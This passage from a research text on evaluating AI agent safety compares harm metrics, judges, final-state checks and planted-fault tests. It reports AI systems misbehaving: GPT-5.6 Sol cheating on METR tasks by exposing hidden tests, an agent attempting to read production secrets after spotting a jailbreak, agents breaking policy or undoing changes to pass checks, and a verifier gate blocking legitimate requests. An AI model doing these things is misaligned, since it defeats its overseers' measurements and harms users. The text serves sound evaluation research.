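| Unsafe runs | 60 | 24 |
| Unsafe runs, as a share of prompts | 30% | 12% |
| Unsafe runs, as a share of runs with a call | 50% | 60% |

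The intervention appears to reduce harm by one measure and increase it by the other. Both percentages are correct, and a simple product connects them:

> unsafe share of prompts = share of runs with a call × unsafe share of runs with a call

In the baseline arm this is 60% × 50% = 30%, and in the changed arm it is 20% × 60% = 12%. The changed agent calls tools a third as often, which outweighs the larger unsafe share among the runs where it calls them.

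The share of prompts should be the main result, because the experimenter fixed the 200 prompts before the agents ran. It estimates how often each agent would act unsafely if it received these requests. The intervention itself helped determine which runs include a call, so comparing only those runs has the same weakness as comparing only the runs short enough for the judge to read. In this example, the rise from 50% to 60% among runs with a call could also be chance. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that change is from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 28. The interval for the change in the share of prompts is from a fall of 10 points to a fall of 26.

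The share of runs with a tool call still helps explain the main result. In *Mind the GAP*, the safety instruction raised the share of GPT-5.2's runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%. The share with no call at all rose from 22% to 67%. Among runs with a call, the share without a forbidden one rose only from 11% to 15%. If it had stayed at 11%, the overall share would still have reached 71%, so nearly all of the improvement came from GPT-5.2 calling tools in fewer runs.

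Cartagena and Teixeira similarly attribute Claude's high score mainly to tool avoidance. Without the safety instruction, Claude made no call in 74% of runs, and only 24% of its runs with a call were safe, against 11% to 15% for the other models. This reading seems too harsh. Making no call is often the right response to a request for forbidden data, and counting only runs with a call leaves out the runs in which the model refused properly. Harmful prompts alone can't show whether an agent makes no call because it recognises harm or because it avoids tools in general.

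Dividing the number of unsafe calls by the total number of calls is even riskier. If an agent makes 300 calls across 60 runs, including one unsafe call per run, 20% of its calls are unsafe. If it then adds 300 harmless look-ups to those runs, the share falls to 10%, although the agent does the same harm.

### A safer agent or one that has stopped working

To tell these apart, the researcher needs legitimate tasks that require the same tools. If the changed agent in the example still completed nearly all of them, the fall from 30% to 12% would be a gain in safety. If it completed only a third as many as before, most of the fall might come from the agent doing less overall.

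Gupta and colleagues give real examples of both. For each of five models, they found a "refusal direction" that separates harmful chat prompts from harmless ones. They then steered the model along it at several strengths. The table shows two of the models.

| Model and steering strength | Harmful prompts with a call | Unsafe, of all harmful prompts | Unsafe, of runs with a call | Benign prompts with a call |
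|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 39% | 27% | 70% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B, 5 | 31% | 17% | 56% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B, 11 | 2% | 1% | 25% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, none | 77% | 52% | 67% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 9 | 49% | 36% | 73% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 20 | 3% | 2% | 80% | 12% |

At a steering strength of 5, Mistral-7B became safer by both measures and used its tools on benign prompts as often as before. At 11, its unsafe rate and its tool use on benign prompts both fell almost to zero. With Llama, the two measures moved in opposite directions, as in the invented example, and tool use on benign prompts fell too. Llama's unsafe rate without steering was 29% in the paper's main experiment and 52% here, so only figures from the same experiment are comparable. A tool call on a benign prompt is a weaker sign of competence than a completed task, because the models in these experiments only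 wrote the calls and no tool ran.

In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues measured each model's position along the refusal direction when it read the chat version of a request, then restored that value when it read the version with tools. This removed 24% of Qwen's unsafe calls and 90% of Gemma's, mostly because the models made no call at all, rather than a safer one. Of the runs that still included a tool call, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

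Suppressing the refusal direction had mixed effects. Llama's unsafe rate fell from 45% to 36% as a share of prompts, but rose from 61% to 64% as a share of runs with a tool call. Command R's rose from 12% to 18% of prompts but fell from 89% to 78% of runs with a call. Gemma's unsafe rate fell from 13% to zero, which could be mistaken for a complete success, but it made no calls and its output had broken down into repetitive or meaningless text.

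Fine-tuning can fail in the same way. Nawal and colleagues trained seven models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, with no tool calls in the training data. In three of them, harmful page fetches fell by 19.6 to 61.5 points, while the models still fetched the page for 95% to 99% of benign requests. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped fetching pages for benign requests, and Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated tool-call markers. Nawal and colleagues therefore did not count these last three models as evidence that text refusals carry over to tool calls. They trained each model only once, so the size of the reductions in the three successful models is uncertain.

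AgentHarm includes a benign version of every task for this kind of comparison. With a jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse and 82% on the benign ones, so the jailbreak seems to have left its ability intact. Yildirim used the benign tasks to test a milder change, adding a short description of the user at the start of the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5's score on them fell from 59.5% to 50.7%, and to 44.6% when the description mentioned a mental health condition. Any fall in its harm score would have to be weighed against this loss of useful work.

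### What action-level checks miss

A check that looks at one call at a time will miss harm that comes from several calls together. Cartagena and Teixeira give the example of an agent that queries a patient list and a medication database separately and combines the results into restricted information. They cite an attack called STAC, which succeeded more than 90% of the time by chaining calls that were harmless on their own. The payroll rule above handles one simple chain because it tracks which file IDs belong to payroll files. It would fail if the assistant copied the payroll file to a new document called "March notes" and emailed that. Extending the payroll label to every copy would catch this, but the check would still miss salaries the assistant typed into the body of an email.

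Logging scripted calls as they run, as described earlier, does not help if a script contacts the mail server directly, because that leaves no tool call to test. The judge in *ANCHOR* receives the conversation and the files the agent created, so it can at least read the script. Finding out what the script did may require inspecting the environment.

The same call can also have different purposes. Nawal and colleagues note that fetching a harmful page can be appropriate if the task is to classify or moderate it. In other cases, knowing the purpose may change the explanation but not the verdict. In one run from *Mind the GAP*, Claude identified the request as a jailbreak in its reasoning, but concluded that it could proceed and leave the access controls to allow or block the calls. It tried to read four production secrets, and the blocking software stopped it. The check correctly recorded four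 forbidden attempts, but only the reasoning shows that Claude was relying on a safeguard it had not verified.

Finally, an agent can do harm through its text instead of its tool calls. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models. It often answered the rest from memory, and a GPT-4o judge rated 64.5% of those answers harmful. Counting both fetches and harmful answers raised its harm rate from 7.8% to 67.2%, the third highest of the seven. A check of tool calls alone would have ranked Mistral-7B safest, so the researcher still needs a judge to read what the agent writes, including in runs with no tool calls.

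## Checking the final state of the environment

A final-state check is a program that inspects what the agent's tools acted on, such as a drive, a database or a mail server, after a run ends. It can detect harm that rules about tool calls miss, for example when a script contacts the mail server directly and leaves no call to test. Like an action-level check, it usually ignores the agent's prose. But it misses any harm that doesn't change the environment, including most reading of private data.

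### Comparing the environment before and after a run

The researcher restores the environment to a fixed starting state, takes a snapshot, lets the agent run and takes a second snapshot. A program then lists the differences and compares them with the changes that the task requires and the changes that it forbids. For the office assistant, the list might look like this:

| Difference between the snapshots | Type |
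|---|---|
| Dana's inbox has a new email with the travel file attached | Required |
| The same email has the payroll file attached | Forbidden |
| The drive shows a new "last opened" time for the travel file | Irrelevant |

The assistant completed the task but also did harm, so the check should return a separate verdict on each. The agent failed the task if a required change is missing, and it did harm if a forbidden change is present. *AppWorld*, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps through code, tests for both task completion and unintended changes, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). The check also needs a rule for differences that fit none of the three types, and the strictest option is to treat them all as forbidden.

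The customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) checks the state of a database after the agent finishes. In one task, a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves her more money. The only correct change to the shop's database is the return of the bottle. The agent can look up any number of orders and word its messages in any way, but it passes only if the final database is identical to the correct one.

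The program that compares the databases never receives the transcript, so its verdict on a given final database can't change when an intervention doubles the transcript's length, removes apologies or makes the agent write scripts. The intervention can still change the database itself, for instance if longer runs hit a step limit before the agent enters the return, but that is a real change in performance.

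τ-bench also has a second test, which does read text. In the water-bottle task, the agent's messages must contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64", the amounts the customer would save under each option. An agent that rounded to whole dollars would fail with a perfect database. A researcher who uses both tests should record their results separately, because a change in style can affect the text test.

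### How often the checks agree with people

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents checking programs for 33 desktop applications and compares them with a language-model judge. People assessed one completed run for each of 120 tasks. The programs' verdicts matched theirs on 113 tasks, and the judge's verdicts matched on 95. The judge picked the steps most likely to contain evidence and looked at their screenshots, where serious mistakes can be tiny. For example, an agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, which a program can detect by reading the cells.

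The tasks favoured the programs, because Wei and colleagues kept only tasks that a program could check. They left out 17 that needed a visual judgement, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes. They also found 76 cases in 450 trial runs where the program was wrong, and fixed 68 of them. This raised the programs' agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%, compared with 79.2% (95 out of 120) for the judge. More than half of the programs' advantage therefore came from the repairs, so a researcher who uses a final-state check without testing it may gain little over a judge.

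These checks suit comparisons in which the agent's tools change, as one experiment in *OpenComputer* shows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the same 343 tasks through the graphical interface and through the command line, and completed 73.0% with the graphical interface and 67.2% with the command line. A judge would have had to read screenshots and mouse actions in one case and shell commands in the other, while the checking programs tested the finished files the same way in both. Some of the 5.8-point gap may be chance, but a difference in how well a judge reads screenshots and commands can't explain it.

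### Forbidden writes that judges passed

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran the most detailed comparison of judges and final-state checks, on τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, worked through 90 airline and retail tasks three times under each of four approval-gate settings, for a total of 2,160 runs. Im scored every run in four ways:

- native scoring, the benchmark's own comparison of the final database and required actions with the correct ones
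- a GPT-4.1-mini judge that read the transcript
- the same judge with the company's policy document added
- a rule that compared whether the task called for a write (a change to the database) with whether the log recorded one

The judge gave the same verdict on a second reading in 98.2% of runs but agreed with native scoring in only 56.2%, so its consistency did not make it accurate. Almost all its errors were too lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that native scoring failed, and failed only 17 that native scoring passed.

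To find out which scores were right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs by hand. In 11 of them, the agent had made a forbidden write, such as cancelling a reservation against policy. The judge passed all 11 when it read shortened transcripts and 10 when it read the full ones. When it also had the policy document, it passed all 11 with both kinds of transcript. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed 6. When Im gave it the policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered fully correct.

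Native scoring and the rule both caught all 11 runs that the annotators defined as having a write the task did not call for. That result was almost guaranteed, because the rule flags every such write. The rule did badly on other mistakes, missing 25 runs in which a write was due but the agent wrote the wrong thing or wrote at the wrong time.

Im's figures also show how each method would perform in a comparison of two agents. Im gives the errors as shares of all runs, so dividing them by the estimated shares of wrong and correct runs (43.2% and 56.8%) gives each method's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The last column shows the result of applying the earlier formula for equal error rates in both arms to a true fall of 10 points.

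| Method | Wrong runs failed | Correct runs failed | A true fall of 10 points in wrong runs appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 84% | 20% | 6.4 points |
| Rule comparing expected and recorded writes | 50% | 3% | 4.7 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini, full transcript | 11% | 2% | 0.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full transcript | 70% | 23% | 4.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full transcript and policy | 100% | 74% | 2.6 points |

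The GPT-4.1-mini judge would hide nearly all of a large improvement even if its errors were the same in both arms. Native scoring does best, but it marks one correct run in five as failed. The figures are rough because they rest on 120 labelled runs, and one of the two annotators was Im. They cover only customer-service tasks, and all the judges came from one company.

### A gate that blocked legitimate requests

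Im's experiment also tested approval gates. In the gated settings, a GPT-4.1-mini verifier checked each proposed write against the policy. Depending on the setting, the system logged the verifier's objection, returned it to the agent for another try, or blocked the write. Without gates, 60 of 540 runs (11.1%) contained a forbidden write, 58 of them in the airline tasks. The gates did not significantly reduce this rate.

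In the retail tasks, which had almost no forbidden writes, the strictest gate may have done harm. Im compared GPT-4.1's runs in pairs, one with the gate and one without. In 17 pairs, only the run without the gate wrote or refrained from writing as the task required, and in 4 pairs only the run with the gate did. The difference is not significant after correction for Im's eight tests, but the logs of two failed runs show how the gate can cause harm.

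The verifier read a digest of the conversation that kept at most 800 characters of each message. In one run, an order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, so the verifier never received it. It rejected a legitimate change to the order five times because nothing confirmed the status, and the gate then ended the run. In the other run, the digest had dropped the messages in which the customer proved her identity, and the agent gave up after three rejections.

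The judge passed both runs because the conversations were polite, while native scoring failed them because the required changes were missing. A researcher with only the judge's scores could have concluded that the gate did no harm. Im did not measure how many other runs failed for the same reason.

### Judges that can inspect the environment

When a task has too many acceptable results for a program to list, a judge with tools can open the finished files or query the database. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on 516 agent runs from 155 tasks. For the office, file and database tasks, it repeated the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment to recreate the final state, then let the judge explore that state.

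The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of real successes that a judge labels as successes and the share of its "success" labels that are correct.

| Task | GPT-5-mini, reading only | GPT-5-mini, inspecting | DeepSeek-V3.2, reading only | DeepSeek-V3.2, inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Word | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Excel | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
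| Files and folders | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Postgres database | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| All tasks, including web search | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Inspection helped most with office documents, perhaps because it is hard to tell from a list of clicks what the finished slide looks like. It helped least with databases, where the log already contains the agent's commands. The F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that calls every run a success scores 66.7 when half the runs are successes. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 by reading alone, higher than GPT-5-mini with inspection. F1 also can't be used in the formulas for judged rates, because it doesn't give sensitivity and the false-alarm rate separately.

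Like a judge that searches a log, a judge that inspects the environment may see a smaller share of the evidence in one arm, in this case the one where the agent changes more files. That share probably matters, since Shi and colleagues found that DeepSeek's scores rose when they let it take more turns. A researcher can reduce this problem by giving the judge a list of the differences between the snapshots to show it where to look. Each judge should also get its own copy of the final state, since a judge with tools could alter the evidence.

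### Harm that leaves the final state unchanged

Reading data usually doesn't change the environment. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) divides an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, and in its formal model only writing changes the environment. If the office assistant opened the payroll file and told the user everyone's salary, the drive would not change. An email leaves a trace on the mail server, but a check that only compares snapshots of the drive will miss it.

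This gap can make the rate of harm appear to change between two arms when it hasn't. Suppose 20% of runs are harmful in both arms. In the baseline arm, half of the harmful runs delete files and half reveal salaries, but after the intervention all of them reveal salaries. If the check only compares files, measured harm would fall from 10% to zero. The check's sensitivity has fallen only because the kind of harm changed, as with the earlier shift from blatant to subtle leaks. Adding the drive's access log and a record of outgoing network traffic to the snapshots would close part of the gap, but detecting salaries revealed to the user would still require an action-level rule or a judge.

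An agent can also undo a change before the second snapshot. The assistant might make the payroll folder public, wait while somebody downloads it, and make it private again, so the two snapshots would match. Logging every write, or taking a snapshot after each one, would reveal the temporary change. This matters most for interventions that might teach an agent to undo its changes, because the same harm could still occur without showing up in the final snapshot.

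### Correct results that the check rejects

A final-state check can also fail a run that went well. Yao and colleagues tried to avoid this in τ-bench by writing tasks with only one correct final database. They ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and checked the tasks with low success rates for ambiguities. Ordinary tasks are rarely this specific. If a user asks for a summary of the March costs, the agent might save it under any of a dozen sensible names.

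An intervention can shift the agent from one acceptable result to another. If the check expects "march_summary.txt" and the changed agent writes "March summary.txt", its success rate will drop sharply even though the user would be equally happy with either file. A safer check tests for properties, such as a new text file in the right folder with the right total in it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend that the reference answer cover every state a successful agent could reach. They also recommend checking parts of the environment unrelated to the task, which can reveal unexpected damage.

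The environment may also change on its own, as clocks advance, programs write temporary files and mail arrives. Running the environment for the same length of time without an agent shows which differences to ignore. An intervention that makes runs longer gives these background changes more time to build up, and without this comparison the check will count them as the agent's.

### Passing by a forbidden route

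An agent can reach the right final state in the wrong way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that in τ-bench, an agent can break the policy by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass. In the environment from Mohammadi (2026), *trajectory-judge*, an agent can similarly pay a correct refund without checking whether the customer is eligible.

Cao and colleagues tried to measure how common this is. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted the τ-bench tasks four times, and a GPT-5 judge checked the runs for violations. Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench passed contained at least one violation. Disqualifying those runs changed the ranking of the models and lowered the share of tasks that a model passed in all four attempts from 18–58% to 2–24%.

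These shares may be too high. The violations include leaving a customer's question unanswered, which is a fault but seldom harmful. The judge also had the policy document, and Im found that GPT-5.6 Sol became far too strict when given it. Im cites Rabinovich and colleagues, who found hidden policy violations in 8% to 17% of state-changing calls in the airline tasks even when the final state was correct. This range doesn't contradict the larger figures because it is a share of calls rather than runs. Even at the lower rates, violations are common enough that checking only the final state can miss an intervention's effect on how the agent gets its results.

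An agent can also pass a final-state check by doing nothing. In some of τ-bench's airline tasks, the user asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the original one. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passes 35%. An intervention that made the GPT-4o agent return only empty responses would therefore raise its score by 3 percentage points.

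The problem is worse in a test for harm, where an agent that does nothing passes every check for forbidden changes. A researcher can reveal the problem by running such an agent through the check and publishing its score next to the others. It also helps to report results separately for tasks that require a change and tasks that don't, since a broken agent will fail every task that requires a change.

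### One set of runs and three time horizons

An agent that cheats can fully satisfy a final-state check. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A 50% time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). It does not describe how long the agent runs.

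METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model that METR had tested in the same scaffold. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

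| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. It also selects runs based on the agent's behavior, which is the mistake described earlier for runs too long to judge.

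The same choice can reverse a comparison between two arms. Suppose that out of 100 baseline runs, 50 succeed honestly, 10 succeed by cheating and 40 fail. After an intervention, 45 succeed honestly, 30 succeed by cheating and 25 fail.

| Treatment of cheating | Baseline arm | Changed arm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 50.0% | 45.0% | −5.0 points |
| Discard the run | 55.6% | 64.3% | +8.7 points |
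| Count as success | 60.0% | 75.0% | +15.0 points |

METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats, so even a new system prompt could change the cheating rate. The researcher should decide how to count runs that cheat before seeing any scores, and report the cheating rate in each arm as a separate result. Detecting the cheating still requires a judge, a check of the agent's actions or a person, because the final state looks like a success.

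### When the three checks disagree

Each kind of check misses different harm, so disagreements between them help show what happened in a run. The researcher should count every pattern in the table below separately for each arm. For example, if the pattern in the top row is much more common in the changed arm, the judge is probably missing more harm there, which makes the judged difference too favourable to the intervention. In the table, "flag" means that the judge called the run harmful, the action-level check found a forbidden call, or the final-state check found a forbidden change.

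| Judge | Action-level check | Final-state check | Most likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | Flag | Flag | The agent did harm and the judge missed it | Count the run as harmful, and find out whether the judge's transcript included the call |
| No flag | Flag | No flag | The call failed, a gate blocked it, it only read or sent data, the agent undid it, or the rule is too broad | Look up whether the call ran and what it returned, then apply the written definition of harm |
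| No flag | No flag | Flag | The agent used a route that the rule doesn't cover, such as a script, or the environment changed by itself | Match the change to a step in the log, and run the environment without an agent |
| Flag | No flag | No flag | The harm is in what the agent wrote or read, or the judge raised a false alarm | Have a person read the run, because neither program can settle it |
| Flag | Flag | No flag | The agent leaked data, reversed a change, or tried something that didn't work | Count the run as harmful if the definition covers leaks, temporary changes or attempts |
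| Flag | No flag | Flag | The agent did harm by a route that the rule doesn't cover | Count the run as harmful, extend the rule, and apply the new rule to both arms |

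## Testing the judge with planted faults and rewritten transcripts

Disagreements between the three checks can suggest that a judge misses more harm in one arm, but someone still has to work out which check was right. Planted faults avoid that problem because the researcher already knows the fault is there. The researcher adds one fault to a run that went well and sees whether the judge flags it. Edits that change only a run's length or format can test how the judge responds to those changes.

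### Why recall can flatter a judge

Recall, also called sensitivity, is not enough to score a test with planted faults, because a judge can achieve high recall by flagging nearly everything. In Mohammadi's test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 of the clean ones.

Reporting the false-alarm rate next to recall would expose that judge, but may not expose a less extreme one. Suppose a judge flags most refunds and few refusals, whether or not they contain a fault. If most of the planted faults are in refunds, the judge's recall will be well above its average false-alarm rate, even though the faults had no effect on its verdicts.

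The remedy is to compare each faulty run with its clean parent, the correct run that the researcher edited to make it. The judge reads the two separately. Paired discrimination is its flag rate on the faulty runs minus its flag rate on their parents, which is the same as

> paired discrimination = (pairs with only the faulty run flagged − pairs with only the parent flagged) ÷ all pairs

For example, a judge might flag both runs in 30 of 100 pairs, only the faulty run in 45, only the parent in 5, and neither in 20. Its recall is 75%, but it flags 35% of the parents, so its discrimination is 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.40. A judge whose flags don't depend on the planted faults scores about zero, however many runs it flags.

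### Six faults at a support desk

Mohammadi built a simulated support desk where an agent handles refund requests with seven tools. Under a written procedure, the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and check eligibility before it pays. The refund tool does not enforce this procedure, so an agent can skip the eligibility check and still refund the right amount.

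A fixed script handles every request correctly and supplies 100 clean runs. To make a faulty run, a program edits one step of a scripted run and replays the edited calls in a fresh environment, so the tool results fit the new calls. The program makes 50 faulty runs for each of six faults. The labels for all 400 runs follow from how the runs were made, so nobody has to read the runs to label them.

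The table shows how Qwen2.5-14B performed in two judging roles. As the reply-only judge, it read the customer's request and the agent's final reply. As the step-checking judge, it read the whole run and had to compare each step with the procedure.

| Planted fault | Breaks the outcome? | Changes the reply? | Reply-only judge: recall, discrimination | Step-checking judge: recall, discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
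| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | No | 34%, 0.00 | 100%, 1.00 |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | No | No | 34%, 0.00 | 100%, 1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | Only if a restocking fee was due | No | 74%, 0.00 | 100%, 1.00 |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | Yes | No | 76%, 0.00 | 100%, 1.00 |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | Yes | Yes | 100%, 0.66 | 96%, 0.96 |
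| Adds an invented promise to the reply | No | Yes | 50%, 0.16 | 18%, 0.18 |

For the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge received the same text for the faulty run and its parent, so its discrimination had to be zero. Its recall could still be high on the two refund faults, because they occur only where a refund is due, and the judge flagged most runs on those requests anyway. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, 10 of 17 clean refunds with a restocking fee, 10 of 16 clean runs on orders already refunded, and none of the other 50 clean runs.

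The reply-only judge's flag rates were still misleading after the faults were split by whether they broke the outcome, meaning that the run ended without the correct refund or escalation. The judge flagged 84% of the outcome-breaking faults and 45% of the others, so it seemed fairly good at catching the serious ones. Comparing the faulty transcripts with their parents cuts these figures to 39% and 5%. All of the 39% comes from runs that stopped early, the only outcome-breaking fault that shows in the reply. A final-state check would have caught every outcome-breaking fault, so a judge is most useful for faults that leave the outcome intact.

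The step-checking judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs, but it rarely caught an invented promise. In one run, the agent replied that it had cancelled a subscription, though the log showed no subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. A majority vote over three readings caught slightly fewer of these promises (16%), mostly because all three readings made the same mistake.

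Of the four invented promises, the judge flagged the one about a 10-euro voucher in 8 of 8 runs and the other three in only 1 of 42. Recall would therefore have been 100% in a test that used only the voucher promise and 2% in a test that left it out. Researchers should plant each fault in several wordings, especially if the intervention changes how the agent writes.

### What the judge sees and what it is asked

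These two judges differed in both their view and their instruction. Mohammadi later ran all four combinations with the same model and output format:

| View | Instruction | Discrimination, reply unchanged | Discrimination, invented promises | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0.00 | 0.14 | 22.7% |
| Request and reply | Check each step | −0.01 | 0.18 | 15.6% |
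| All steps | Judge the reply | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0% |
| All steps | Check each step | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0% |

When the judge wasn't shown the agent's steps, no instruction made up for their absence. When it was shown them, telling it to check each step instead of judging only the reply raised discrimination from 0.69 to 1.00. The gain came entirely from the two kinds of faulty look-up. With the reply-only instruction, the judge already flagged all 100 improper refunds, but it flagged only 32 of 50 look-ups for an invented product and 6 of 50 repeated order look-ups. Neither showing the judge the steps nor telling it to check them made it catch invented promises reliably.

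Seeing tool results can help a judge as much as seeing the tool calls. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 faults, such as a tenfold overdose or an order for the wrong patient, in correct runs on simulated health records. Six open models judged the runs. On faults that left the final answer unchanged, their average discrimination was −0.01 when they saw only the task and the answer, 0.46 when they also saw the tool calls, and 0.81 when they saw the results too. The false-alarm rate fell from 54% to 39% with the calls, and to 7% with the results added.

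Changing the instruction moved discrimination by at most 0.10 in Ghafouri's experiment, compared with 0.31 in Mohammadi's. This is probably because Ghafouri asked about the safety of the whole task in every instruction, while Mohammadi told the judge in one instruction to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to. A judge's instruction therefore probably matters most when it tells the judge to ignore part of the evidence.

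Showing Ghafouri's judges the agent's reasoning reduced their discrimination on one task, detecting misreported patient values, by 0.18. This matters if the judge sees reasoning in only one arm, as can happen when an intervention replaces the model. If 20% of runs in both arms misreported a value and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, a loss of 0.18 in the changed arm would make its misreporting rate appear 3.6 percentage points lower.

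### Planting the same fault in both arms

Neither experiment measured an intervention, but the method extends easily to two arms:

1. Find tasks on which both arms produced a clean run. Confirm this with action-level and final-state checks, and have a person read at least a sample.
2. Plant the same fault in both runs, in each arm's own format. For the office assistant, this could mean attaching the payroll file to Dana's email, with a direct call in one arm and inside a script in the other.
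3. Replay the edited calls in a fresh environment, and correct any later text that the fault has made inconsistent.
4. Make several copies with the fault near the start, in the middle and near the end, as far as the task allows.
5. Render each faulty run and its parent exactly as the judge will see them, and compare the two texts.
6. Judge every run separately, in random order, with the same version of the judge.

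*SSCBench* (2026) applies a rule similar to the one in step 1, planting a fault only if the agent first solved the clean task. Restricting the test to tasks that both arms completed cleanly keeps it fair, but those tasks are probably easier than average, and the judge may do worse on the rest.

*BabelJudge* (KC, June 2026) describes nine possible edits for step 2, including swapping a tool's name, changing an argument, altering a tool's result and removing a step. The judge then compares the edited run with the original and picks the better one. BabelJudge reports no results for agent runs. If the researcher changes an argument without replaying the call, the old result may no longer match the new argument, and the judge may catch that mismatch instead of the fault.

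Replaying the calls does not remove every such clue. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent refunded too much but its reply still stated the authorised amount. When a real model ran the support desk, it always stated the amount it had refunded. Without a correction in step 3, a judge could therefore do better on planted faults than on real ones.

Step 5 takes almost no effort. If the two texts are identical, the judge can't see the fault, so its discrimination will be zero, apart from random variation. This comparison would have exposed the renderer that Xia and colleagues found, which dropped the tool calls and left most steps blank.

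Step 6 matters because a software update can change a judge's verdicts. Between August and October, Mohammadi updated the program that runs the model but kept the same weights. On the same 100 clean runs, the reply-only judge flagged 33 before the update and 23 after it. Someone who had judged one arm before the update and the other after it could have mistaken this drop for an effect of the intervention. The step-checking judge was much steadier, repeating its verdict on 392 of 400 runs.

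### What the results say about each arm

Paired discrimination is the judge's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate, measured on matched runs. It is the multiplier in the opening section's formula for equal error rates. But the two arms can have equal discrimination and different error rates. For example, if sensitivity and the false-alarm rate were both five points higher in the changed arm, discrimination would be the same but the judged harm rate would be five points higher.

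The researcher therefore has to compare both discrimination and the false-alarm rate. In the examples below, the judge has a discrimination of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 5% in the baseline arm. The true harm rate is 20% in both arms.

| Discrimination, changed arm | False alarms, changed arm | Likely meaning | False change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 5% | No sign of unequal error for this fault | None |
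| 0.65 | 5% | The judge misses more harm in the changed arm | −4.0 points |
| 0.69 | 1% | The judge is more lenient with everything in the changed arm | −7.2 points |
| 0.85 | 10% | The judge flags everything more readily in the changed arm | +5.0 points |
| 0.75 | 15% | The judge mistakes something harmless in the changed arm for harm | +8.0 points |

If discrimination is close to zero in both arms, the judge cannot detect that kind of harm, and similar judged rates are not evidence about it. If discrimination falls only for faults late in the run, truncation is a likely cause. If it falls at every position, that suggests the cause is wording or format, though a long transcript can also make a judge less attentive throughout.

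A judge can also flag a faulty run for the wrong reason. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested judges that check whether cited documents are still in force. They counted a fault as caught only if the judge said that a newer document had replaced the cited one. As a control, they included the same citation with an earlier date, when it was still correct. In a pilot, this control revealed that one model flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date.

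For agent runs, checking whether the judge names the right step seems a better test than checking whether it names the right type of fault. When the planted fault was a step the agent had taken, Mohammadi's step-checking judge named the right step in all 209 runs it flagged. Across all six faults, it named the wrong type in 29% of its detections, partly because the types overlap. The researcher should still use all flags to estimate the false change, because the judged harm rate includes flags raised for the wrong reason.

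### Padding a run and changing its format

If the judge does worse in the changed arm, two tests can help find the cause. In the padding test, the researcher adds harmless steps to a clean baseline run and its faulty copy until each is as long as a typical run in the changed arm, then measures discrimination and false alarms again. The fault, the agent's wording and the call format stay the same, so worse results suggest that length is the cause.

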